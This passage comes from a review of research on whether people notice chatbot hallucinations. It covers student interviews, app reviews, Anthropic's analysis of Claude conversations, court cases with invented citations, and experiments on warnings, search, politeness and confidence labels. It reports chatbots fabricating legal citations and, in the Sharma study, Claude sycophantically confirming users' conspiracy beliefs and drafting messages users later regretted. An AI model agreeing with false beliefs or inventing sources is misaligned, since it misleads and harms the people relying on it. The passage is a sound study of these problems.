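Many people also hold more than one idea of what a model is. In the interviews by Viana and colleagues, 20 of the 36 students switched between treating the model as a machine and treating it as a person. One said it was "just a mathematical framework" and couldn't be trusted, but also called it "he", thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues think that seeing the model as a machine kept this student's expectations realistic, while treating it as a person made correcting it easier to bear. If so, politeness towards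 a chatbot is a poor sign of how much someone trusts it.

### What people do next

Viana and colleagues interviewed 36 students, 35 of whom named hallucination as a risk. To deal with the tool's failures, 32 rewrote their prompts, 31 checked answers outside the chatbot and 12 compared several models. Twenty-two had stopped using the chatbot for particular tasks. One of them no longer asked it for research papers, because finding the real ones among the fakes would take at least as long as an ordinary search. Only one student avoided language models altogether.

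Zhan and colleagues found a similar reluctance to give up ChatGPT. After receiving deceptive answers, 54% of their respondents kept using it as before, 39% used it less and 7% decided to stop. The 7% figure is probably too low for users in general, because the survey excluded anyone who had not used ChatGPT in the past six months. Respondents who checked every answer were more inclined to cut down. Checking may have cancelled out the time ChatGPT saved, or people who already doubted it may have both checked more and used it less.

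People may keep using generative AI even when they are dissatisfied with it. Of the 36 graduate students, 29 justified their continued use by the time it saved and 17 by the demands of their institutions. Some worried about falling behind colleagues who used the tools. They relied on answers from a system they distrusted and put up with the extra checking.

Liu and Lin sort users' responses into total resistance, compromise and concession, and proactive adaptation. The student who stopped using the chatbot to search for papers but kept using it for other work seems closest to compromise and concession, while rewriting prompts is a form of adaptation.

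Telling a chatbot it is wrong often doesn't help. Five of the interviewees who described the result to Zhan and colleagues saw no improvement. Four saw an improvement, and all four had given the chatbot explicit instructions. These interviews date from early 2024, and newer models may respond better. But a chatbot may also change its answer because of sycophancy, so an apology doesn't show that the new answer is right.

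Asking the same question again can be more informative. One student treated an answer as a guess if it changed each time. Kalai and colleagues tested a similar remedy, withholding answers that differed between two attempts. Repeating the question misses some errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

People's descriptions of their own checking aren't always reliable. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always checked information they received, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Yet some who claimed to check everything also said they accepted summaries uncritically. They may have thought only facts needed checking, and not considered that a summary can be false too.

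In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and then answered questions. They did not know beforehand that the study was about checking answers, which made them less likely to check just to please the observers.

Participants sometimes checked an answer because it contradicted what they knew, lacked references, made an unusually bold claim or used language unlike that of the paper it summarized. Nine said that they did not trust language models. Even so, six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model but decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". Six participants, including this one, put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, which is efficient if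 they remember what they haven't checked.

Knowledge of the subject had mixed effects on checking. Participants checked parts of summaries when they knew the paper, but often accepted summaries of papers new to them. One admitted to accepting unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible. Others insisted on checking regardless of how much they knew about the topic. A solicitor interviewed by Zhan and colleagues said he checked almost every answer, but would take one on an unfamiliar subject "as the truth". Apart from those who insisted on checking regardless, these people were least likely to check when they were least able to spot an error unaided.

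A successful check could also make people less careful. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, one participant had received inaccurate quotations before. This participant looked up one quotation, found both parts of it in the paper and left three others unchecked. Many participants also assumed that an answer addressed their question because its opening paragraph repeated their words. Some discovered only after opening the cited papers that the papers did not support the claims.

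Some checks failed altogether. One participant asked three times for sources on a new research topic and received invented references in correct academic format and the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Another participant searched for papers using a tool that wrongly labelled one a systematic review (a survey of existing studies). He said he distrusted the tool, but he believed the label and discarded the paper because he was not interested in systematic reviews.

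## Records of ordinary use: app reviews, conversation ratings and court filings

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 academics doing their own work, but the academics knew someone was watching. App reviews, conversation ratings and court filings come from people's ordinary use of AI, and some of those people could have lost a relationship or a lawsuit.

None of these records gives a detection rate, the share of false answers that people notice. To calculate one, a researcher would have to count every false answer, including those nobody noticed. Suppose an app gives 100,000 false answers in a year. If users notice 40% of them and complain about one in every 1,000 they notice, the developer gets 40 complaints. If users notice only 10% but complain about one in every 250 they notice, the developer also gets 40.

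### Complaints in app stores

For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between January 2022 and December 2024. They filtered these for words such as "AI", "chatbot" or "answer", which left about 350,000, and then for phrases that suggested an error, such as "wrong info", "made up" or "makes no sense", which left about 20,000. A program scored the remaining reviews for relevance. Two researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed that 350 reported hallucinations.

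The published prevalence of 1.75% is 350 reports divided by 20,000 reviews. But the researchers read only 1,000 of those reviews, and 35% of the ones they read were reports. Whether 35% applies to the rest depends on how they chose the 1,000, which they describe both as a random draw within each type of app and as the reviews with the highest scores. A random draw would imply about 7,000 reports among the 20,000 reviews. If they took the highest scores, there were at least 350, but the total is unknown. They also state that 65% of the reviews their program picked out were confirmed reports, which doesn't match 350 out of 1,000.

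Of the 350 reports, 38% concerned wrong facts, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant replies, and 15% invented details such as sources that don't exist. The rest included contradictions, endless repetition, sudden changes of tone and malformed pictures. Only the wrong facts and invented details, 53% together, clearly count as hallucinations. Nonsense may be overrepresented because anyone can spot it, whereas readers notice a wrong date only if they know the right one. Massenon and colleagues conclude that users are quick to identify false facts, but reviews can't support this because users who believed a false fact had no reason to complain about it.

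Reviews that reported a hallucination averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI without reporting one and 3.9 for the apps overall. People who report hallucinations probably do give lower ratings, but the method may have exaggerated the difference. The program gave extra points to strongly negative reviews and to one- or two-star reviews, so if the researchers read the highest-scoring reviews, they were less likely to see one from a satisfied user who mentioned a made-up recipe in passing.

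Reviews leave out people who noticed nothing or didn't bother to complain, and the word lists removed some of the complaints that people did make. A review saying "the AI told me the museum was open on Mondays and it was shut" would have passed the first list but not the second, because it contains none of the published error phrases. The study also covered only English reviews.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

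Chatbot users can rate a conversation on the spot with a thumbs up or thumbs down, whether or not they have noticed an error. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to study conversations that may undermine people's judgement. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They first examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements over to the model, or let it make personal decisions that might go against the user's own values. They called the first risk "reality distortion potential". They measured potential because transcripts seldom show what users went on to believe or do.

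Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each risk. Reality distortion potential counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In a test, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those the person rated severe.

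Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software.

These figures do not measure how often Claude's answers were false. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by making something up. In one recurring pattern, users took coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Opus could also miss ordinary errors, such as a wrong date or dose, because it worked from the transcript and might not recognize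 them as false.

The researchers also used Opus to look for signs that the harm had happened. About 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. Another 270 or so conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. To protect privacy, the researchers relied on model-written summaries, which they acknowledge were not always accurate.

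The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held across subjects. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but it was far below average when they had acted against their own values by following Claude's scripts or moral verdicts.

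Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not follow the same users before and after they acted, so the ratings don show that people like such advice until they have acted on it. Opus also used expressions of regret to help identify the low-rated group, so low ratings were to be expected there. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because users who noticed that Claude was misleading them, and minded, would probably have given it fewer thumbs up than average.

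A user who gives a false or harmful answer a thumbs up may have noticed the problem but liked the tone or found another part of the conversation useful. The rating also doesn't show how the same user would have rated a less agreeable reply, which experiments on flattering advice can test. In preference votes, which researchers have used to study refusals, users at least choose between two replies.

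High ratings for misleading conversations could affect later models, because developers use human preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out harmful agreement or direction, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were harmful. The scores therefore did little to filter out harmful replies, but they did not favor them as strongly as users' ratings would suggest.

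Ratings leave out everyone who didn't submit one. Someone who followed bad advice and never returned to the conversation left no sign of regret in it, so Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as minimums. The kinds of people who submit ratings can also change over time. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. This may reflect a real increase, or users may have submitted fewer complaints about simple failures as models improved, which would raise the share of risky conversations in the sample even if they were no more frequent overall.

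### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have a professional duty to check the cases they cite, and they can look up whether a case exists, but some still don't check. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 and had found 2,334 around the world by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

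Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. In every such case, the person who filed the document missed the material and someone else, usually an opponent or a judge, caught it. The collection leaves out invented citations that the filer removed in time and those that nobody ever caught. A researcher would need to know the number of each to work out how often filers detect invented citations.

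Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list, which also includes suspected and disputed errors. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many documents each group wrote with the help of AI.

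The count has fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This is probably part of the explanation, but courts can rule many months after a filing, and he may not yet have found all the recent decisions. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. An opponent has little reason to point those out, so a fall in invented cases doesn't show that lawyers are checking AI's work more carefully.

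The July 2026 extradition ruling in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026) shows how invented cases can get past several professionals. Romania wanted two people returned to serve short sentences. One of them, Tobosaru, had received four months for selling fireworks without a licence. English law required a sentence of at least four months for extradition, and the appeals depended on whether to count the total sentence or the sentence for each offence. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, acted for the Romanian courts.

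In 2025 the CPS cited two nonexistent cases in a document opposing the appeals. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS thought the citations had probably come from AI, but saw the critical failing as human, because the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the less senior barrister on the case then repeated both citations in a second document, and that nobody noticed the problem when a High Court judge gave permission for the appeals in September 2025.

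Junior counsel eventually questioned the citations internally, shortly before the other side raised them. In the main written argument of February 2026, the barristers no longer relied on the citations but did not say that they were false. Mr Justice Sweeting dismissed both appeals, and the invented cases had no effect on the outcome. Lee, quoted in Legal Futures, warns that later readers may assume someone has checked a citation because it appears in more than one document.

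CPS managers then reviewed 78 of the same lawyer's cases and found no similar errors. This was useful because it covered work that nobody had complained about. The result suggests an isolated lapse, but the evidence is limited. If 2% of the lawyer's cases contained an invented citation, there would still be about a one in five chance of finding none in a sample of 78.

Even a published ruling may not explain how an error arose. In October 2026 the High Court considered another CPS document, which cited a non-existent 2024 case three times. The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reports that the judges called this unsatisfactory but did not explain how the false citation got into the document. A Ukrainian account of the Guardian's reporting, Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), traces the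 citation to an AI answer that appeared during a web search.

Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Lee considers them a significant problem and thinks his list may include only a small fraction of the cases. Opponents have good reason to look up the cases cited against them, so they probably catch invented citations more often than ordinary users catch false answers. But many lower-court rulings are never published, so some of the errors that judges and opponents catch are missing from both lists.

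## Experiments on telling false answers from correct ones

Unlike court filings and app reviews, experiments let researchers count the false answers that people believed as well as the ones they caught.

### The standard design

To test whether people can spot false answers about famous scientists, a researcher could write several versions of the answer to each question. For a question about Marie Curie's birth, the correct version would say Warsaw in 1867, a slightly false one Warsaw in 1871, and a badly false one Marseille in 1902. If she instead compared a correct answer about Curie with a false one about Isaac Newton, people might rate the first higher simply because they know more about Curie.

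A third of the participants see each version. The researcher rotates the versions from question to question, so everyone sees all three kinds but nobody sees the same question twice. Participants rate the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

In a 2024 experiment, 419 people from Prolific judged the accuracy of answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They rated correct answers as the most accurate, slightly false ones as less accurate and badly false ones as the least accurate. The model is long out of date, but this matters less here than in a study of how often models make mistakes, because participants judged only the text. Nahar and colleagues also found in their 2026 experiment that people rated correct answers as more accurate than false ones, however often the chatbot refused to answer.

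Small fabrications are probably harder to spot than large ones, as the 2024 result suggests, but the ratings alone don't prove it. An answer with one wrong date among several correct details is mostly accurate, so someone who noticed the error might still give it a 3 or a 4. Averages can also hide how many people were fooled. If half the participants give a false answer a 4 and the other half give it a 2, the average is 3, which looks like mild doubt even though half believed the answer.

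Researchers can avoid both problems by asking for a yes-or-no judgement. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, a 2026 brain-recording study of 27 people, measured how well participants recognized hallucinated words as they read. Participants were right 84% of the time. They recognized 91% of words that gave a wrong relation between two things, 89% of wrong entities and 86% of wrong attributes, but these differences were not statistically significant. People probably do much worse when they read a whole answer for its content and have no reason to inspect each word.

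### Separating ability from suspicion

Someone who calls every answer false will catch every hallucination, even if they can't tell false answers from correct ones. Psychologists who study uncertain judgements use signal detection theory to separate this ability from a general tendency to call answers false. The theory uses the hit rate, H, which is the share of false answers that a person flags as false, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of correct answers that the person wrongly flags.

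Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Bias, written c, measures how reluctant the person is to flag anything:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, while larger shares become positive and smaller ones become negative. A d′ of 0 means the person flags false and correct answers equally often. The person tends to let answers pass if c is positive and to flag them if c is negative.

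A hypothetical user flags 70% of false answers and 20% of correct ones. Since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. The user has some ability to tell false answers from correct ones (d′) and is slightly reluctant to flag answers (c).

Suppose a warning leads this user to flag 80% of false answers and 30% of correct ones. The user catches more false answers, but d′ is still 1.37. Only c has changed, from 0.16 to −0.16, so the warning has made the user more suspicious but no better at telling false answers from correct ones. If the user had flagged 80% of false answers and still 20% of correct ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.68. An experiment that uses only false answers can't distinguish these two outcomes.

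### Why general warnings sometimes fail

In the 2024 experiment, one group saw a general warning that the answers might be inaccurate. These participants rated both slightly and badly false answers lower than the group without a warning did, and they pressed "dislike" more often. Their ratings of correct answers did not differ significantly. The warning seems to have helped them tell false answers from correct ones, because general suspicion would have lowered the ratings of correct answers too. But the effect was small, and the experiment may have missed an equally small drop for correct answers.

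A German experiment seems to contradict this result. In October 2023, researchers asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. The participants read a conversation in which a chatbot explained what these tiny particles do and what health risks they might carry. One group also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

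The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Both differences were roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. People who saw the disclaimer rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but this difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance was worth attention. People's ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer.

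The two experiments agree more than they seem to. The sunscreen chatbot gave only correct information, and the disclaimer did no harm because it left people's belief in that information intact. The 2024 warning didn't significantly change ratings of correct answers either. The sunscreen experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped people spot a false claim.

The sunscreen researchers suggest other explanations. The information may have fitted what people already believed, the disclaimer may have been too general, or people may have ignored it. Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on what they had been told about the chatbot's sources. But the disclaimer had no significant effect even among those who passed, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

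The accuracy of the information can't explain every failed warning either. In the health-assistant experiment described earlier, *Chat but Verify* gave every participant false information. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and McVerry reports that this cue alone did not make people trust the chatbot less. If the experiment's eight groups were equal in size, each had about 60 people, so comparing everyone who saw the icon with everyone who had no such aid would mean comparing about 120 people with another 120. A comparison of that size would detect a true effect of a fifth of a standard deviation only about one time in three.

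The tasks also differed. Participants in the 2024 experiment rated the accuracy of several answers in turn, so they could apply the warning to each and compare answers. Liao and Sundar's participants submitted one prompt, and those in the sunscreen experiment read one conversation on a subject that few people know much about. Because a warning doesn't identify the error, it may mainly help readers who already know enough to find it.

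Notes that are much more specific than a general warning have much larger effects, like the one that labeled an exchange as fabricated in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But a developer can add such a note only after learning that the answer is false, and could then correct the answer instead. Chatbots can show a general warning all the time because it doesn't require this knowledge, but for the same reason it can't help a reader choose which answer to check.

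### Searching the web

Readers can compare an answer with web search results. In a 2025 experiment, 560 people rated correct, slightly false and badly false answers from a language model. One group saw only the answers, another also saw a fixed set of search results for each answer, and the third could run their own searches. Participants also reported how confident they were in their ratings and what they thought of the model overall.

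Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers. Only people who ran their own searches gave higher ratings to correct answers, and they were also more confident in their judgements. Suppose people without search results gave correct answers an average of 3.8 and false ones 3.0. If supplied results lowered the second figure to 2.6, discernment would rise from 0.8 to 1.2. If people's own searches also raised the first figure to 4.1, it would rise to 1.5. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the results.)

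Someone who finds support for a correct answer has a reason to use it, which a warning can't provide. People who search for themselves can also choose which claim to check and try again if the first results don't settle it. Search results supplied by someone else may cover the general topic but leave out the detail that is wrong in the answer. People may also have been more convinced by evidence because they had found it themselves, which would be a problem whenever a search turned up a poor source.

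Both search groups had a lower opinion of the model overall than the group without search results did. People who searched for themselves also had more faith in its correct answers. This combination is reasonable if they had found errors they would otherwise have missed, and it is closer to calibrated trust than believing or doubting everything.

People don't always use search when it is available. In another experiment, participants answered questions with a chatbot and a web search side by side, a setup meant to make fact-checking easy, but they still relied on the chatbot. In the 2025 experiment, participants' only task was to rate accuracy, which gave them a reason to search that someone with a quick question at home may not have.

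Besides the icon, Liao and Sundar tested a simpler aid, a button that checked whether evidence supported the chatbot's claims. Some participants had to click it to continue, and others could choose whether to click. According to McVerry, trust fell only among those who clicked. When the button was optional, this may be partly because people who already doubted the answer were more likely to click. That can't explain any effect of the required button, because everyone in that group had to click it.

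Requiring a click would therefore reach people who see no reason to check. It would also interrupt them every time the chatbot was right, and they might learn to click without reading. Participants used the chatbot only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would. Because all the answers were false, it also can't show whether the button would have raised confidence in correct ones, as people's own searches did in the 2025 experiment.

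### Conversational, polite and human-sounding answers

Liao and Sundar mainly tested whether a conversational chatbot makes people believe false information. Participants used either a more conversational or a less conversational version of a health assistant. Those who used the more conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

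Liao and Sundar explain this with the negative machine heuristic, their term for the common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. When the chatbot used a conversational style, people relied less on this assumption and trusted the chatbot more. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored because it responds to the user's particular question.

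The result shows that a conversational style makes false answers more believable, but not that it makes people worse at telling them from correct ones. The style may raise belief in correct answers by the same amount, which would change c but not d′. People would then believe more false answers and more correct ones, so the overall effect would depend on how often the chatbot was right.

The way text appears on the screen can affect how people judge it. In February 2024, the sunscreen researchers ran a second experiment with 1,059 people. Everyone received the same information, but some thought it came from a chatbot and others from a scientist. Some saw it all at once under headings, while others watched it unfold as a chat with typing indicators. People rated the chat format as more objective, trustworthy and credible than the static text, whether the source was the chatbot or the scientist.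 The researchers had expected the chat format to seem less objective.

They also trusted the scientist more than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and found the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people often think of machines as free of personal bias. Many people evidently start with some doubts about chatbots, and Liao and Sundar's experiment suggests that a conversational style reduces those doubts.

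Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) also found, in *Can you imagine?*, that people were more satisfied with a company's chatbot when it seemed human, and that this reduced the damage a hallucination did to their satisfaction. They recommend that companies use humanlike chatbots. This makes sense if the aim is to keep customers happy, but customers who are less dissatisfied may also be less likely to question an answer.

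Politeness seems to have the opposite effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students 30 difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. 76 students worked alone, 68 had help from a neutral chatbot and 52 from a polite one. Both chatbots were simulated, and answered 21 questions correctly and 9 falsely. One of the four options always matched the false answer, so the researchers could see when a student had believed it.

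Pak and colleagues give the rate of accepted hallucinations as 0.25 with the neutral chatbot and 0.20 with the polite one. These rates fit the students' quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions rather than of the 9 false answers. On that reading, students accepted about 7.5 of the 9 false answers with the neutral chatbot and about 6 with the polite one. Both groups accepted about 19 of the 21 correct answers.

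| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected | 17% | 33% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 11% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Bias (c) | 1.17 | 0.82 |

These values are approximate because they come from rounded group averages. They suggest that students with the polite chatbot were better at telling false answers from correct ones and less reluctant to reject an answer. Pak and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure of sensitivity, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores of 0.79 and 0.80 are close to what the formula gives when its inputs are shares of all 30 questions. When the inputs are shares of each kind of answer, it gives about 0.64 and 0.73. The students were therefore worse at spotting hallucinations than the published scores imply, and politeness made a larger difference.

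Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording made students pay closer attention. Students in that group rated the task as more mentally demanding (4.71 against 3.75) but did not trust the chatbot significantly less.

There are other possible explanations. Pak and colleagues acknowledge that a polite chatbot may have attracted attention because it seemed unusual. The polite answers were also 8 to 10 words longer on average, and the rewriting sometimes changed more than the tone. One false answer credited Hearst Castle in California to an invented architect, Giancarlo Fabbroni. The polite version ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a student could easily have taken as a hint to doubt the answer.

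The instructions for rewriting this answer also called for less conversational text, closer to an encyclopedia entry. Politeness here meant inserting phrases such as "with respect" into a formal paragraph, so the result doesn't contradict Liao and Sundar's finding about conversational chatbots. It is also weak evidence about the effect of the warm, friendly tone that many people would call polite.

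Rejecting more false answers hardly improved the students' scores. They got 39% of the questions right on their own, 68% with the neutral chatbot and 69% with the polite one. A student who always chose the chatbot's answer would have scored 70%. Some students rejected a correct answer, and others rejected a false one but then chose another wrong option. When people know little about a subject and can't look anything up, accepting every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time may be their best strategy, even though they will believe its false answers too.

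Students with a chatbot also rated their knowledge of the topics higher than students without one, even though they gave each rating before seeing the chatbot's answer to that question. Pak and colleagues think that having help available inflated the students' view of their own knowledge. If this happens in ordinary use, people may overestimate how well they can judge an answer when they have a chatbot to consult.

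### When most answers are correct

False answers are usually much more common in experiments than in everyday use. They made up 30% of the answers in the polite-chatbot experiment and all of the answers in Liao and Sundar's. When false answers are rarer, an answer that a reader doubts is more likely to be correct, even if the reader is just as good at telling the two apart.

The hypothetical user from earlier flags 70% of false answers and 20% of correct ones. Suppose this user reads 1,000 answers. If half are false, the user flags 350 false answers and 100 correct ones, so 78% of the flagged answers are false. If one in twenty is false, the user flags 35 false answers and 190 correct ones, so only 16% of the flagged answers are false.

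| False answers per 1,000 | False answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are false | Share of unflagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% | 27% |
| 300 | 210 | 140 | 60% | 14% |
| 50 | 35 | 190 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% | 0.4% |

The user's sensitivity is 1.37 in every row. As false answers become rarer, a larger share of the answers the user flags as false are actually correct, but the answers the user accepts are more likely to be correct. Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of questions wrong on the hard factual test described earlier. At that rate, about 32% of the flagged answers would be false.

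Even a very good judge, who correctly identified 84% of both false and correct answers, would be right about only 22% of the answers they flagged as false if one in twenty answers were false. An experimenter could truthfully report 84% accuracy, but a reader might wrongly conclude that this person's doubts were usually justified.

Whether the user should flag so many answers depends on what happens to the flagged ones. If the user discards them, the user makes 205 mistakes in 1,000 answers, by rejecting 190 correct ones and accepting 15 false ones. Accepting every answer would lead to only 50 mistakes. If the user checks the flagged answers instead, 225 checks turn up 35 errors, or one for every six or seven checks, which is well worth the effort for the dose of a medicine but not for the release date of a film.

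A warning that only makes people more suspicious might raise the share of false answers they flag from 70% to 80% and the share of correct answers they flag from 20% to 30%. If one answer in twenty is false, they would catch 5 more errors per 1,000 answers and make 95 more needless checks. If half are false, they would catch 50 more errors and make 50 more needless checks. A warning may therefore look useful in an experiment with many false answers but be mostly a nuisance in everyday use.

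Users may also flag fewer than 70% of false answers when errors are rare, because a long run of correct answers gives them less reason to stay alert. In the polite-chatbot experiment, students learned after every question whether their own choice was right, which kept reminding them that the chatbot made mistakes. Ordinary users seldom get such feedback. They also read answers to get something done, while participants in most of these experiments had to rate each answer, which suggests that something may be wrong with it.

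The false answers used in experiments also differ from those people normally see. Pak and colleagues told commercial chatbots to give incorrect but plausible answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), a paper on tests for detection programs, argues that deliberately induced hallucinations inevitably differ from those in real conversations, and that results based on them may not be representative.

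For human readers, the most important difference between false answers requested by researchers and errors models make unprompted may be which facts are wrong. A researcher can ask a model for a false answer to any question, including who designed Hearst Castle, which is recorded in many books and websites. Kalai and colleagues showed that models' unprompted factual errors are mostly about things that rarely appear in their training text. Readers are less likely to know these facts and may find little about them in a search. An experiment that uses well-documented facts could therefore lead researchers to overestimate how well people spot hallucinations and how much searching helps with obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday.

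## Confidence labels and sources studied by interview, survey and experiment

Unlike general warnings, confidence labels and sources might help readers decide which answers to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed people about what these cues meant to them, surveyed a larger group about how they checked answers, and ran an experiment to test whether the cues changed people's judgements. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

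### What people take a confidence score to mean

In March 2025, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 each spent an hour discussing their use of AI and looking at mock-ups of a chatbot. In the mock-ups, a user asked about the side effects of a medicine and got one reply labelled as high confidence and another as low. Depending on the version, the labels used the words "high" and "low", percentages (85% and 30%), or phrases such as "reliable sources agree".

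All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

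These readings lead to different behavior. Suppose an answer makes ten statements about a medicine and is labeled "85%". Someone who reads this as the share of statements that are right should expect one or two false ones and look for them. Someone who reads it as the chance that the whole answer is right may decide that the odds are good enough. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer has no reason to look for errors.

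Participants wanted to know how the chatbot arrived at the score, and they often wanted sources too. They treated sources as proof. To one participant, a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research, although he had also followed links to websites that didn't exist. Another said she would probably skip the links if she was in a rush. Participants liked seeing the relevant excerpt from a source because they could compare it with the answer without reading a whole page.

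With only eight participants, all under 30, the interviews can't show how common each reading is.

### What people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, although a third of this group said it happened only rarely.

The survey found that 94.7% of respondents checked answers some of the time. This measure is generous because it seems to count people who rarely checked and used only one of the seven listed steps, such as looking online or asking a friend. Only 39 people said they never checked, and 14 said they always checked.

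The most common steps were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot provided and reading what other people had written. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, and 59% thought so even for everyday matters such as recipes. People may want to see a confidence score without having to ask, or they may doubt a score that the chatbot makes up on request. In either case, few of them had much practice using confidence scores.

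In a survey, 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. The researchers tested similar people a month later, and the results suggested that most of this confidence was misplaced.

### One answer and six displays

In the experiment, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation contained a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure medicine, and either a correct or a false answer. The false plant advice was to water daily and use direct sunlight, although the plant needs little water and indirect light. The false physics answer came from multiplying two numbers instead of dividing them. The false labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

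Participants saw the answer in one of six displays:

- the answer alone
- a label beneath it reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

Participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and false ones 3.63, a discernment of only 0.15, even though some of the errors were large. Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw a confidence cue, those shown a high-confidence cue gave an average rating of 3.77, and those shown a low-confidence cue gave 3.62, so the cue affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

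The researchers put high and low cues on both correct and false answers, so the cues had no connection with the truth. They found no significant difference in the cues' effect between correct and false answers. If the two effects simply add up, the average ratings would be about as follows.

| | High-confidence cue | Low-confidence cue |
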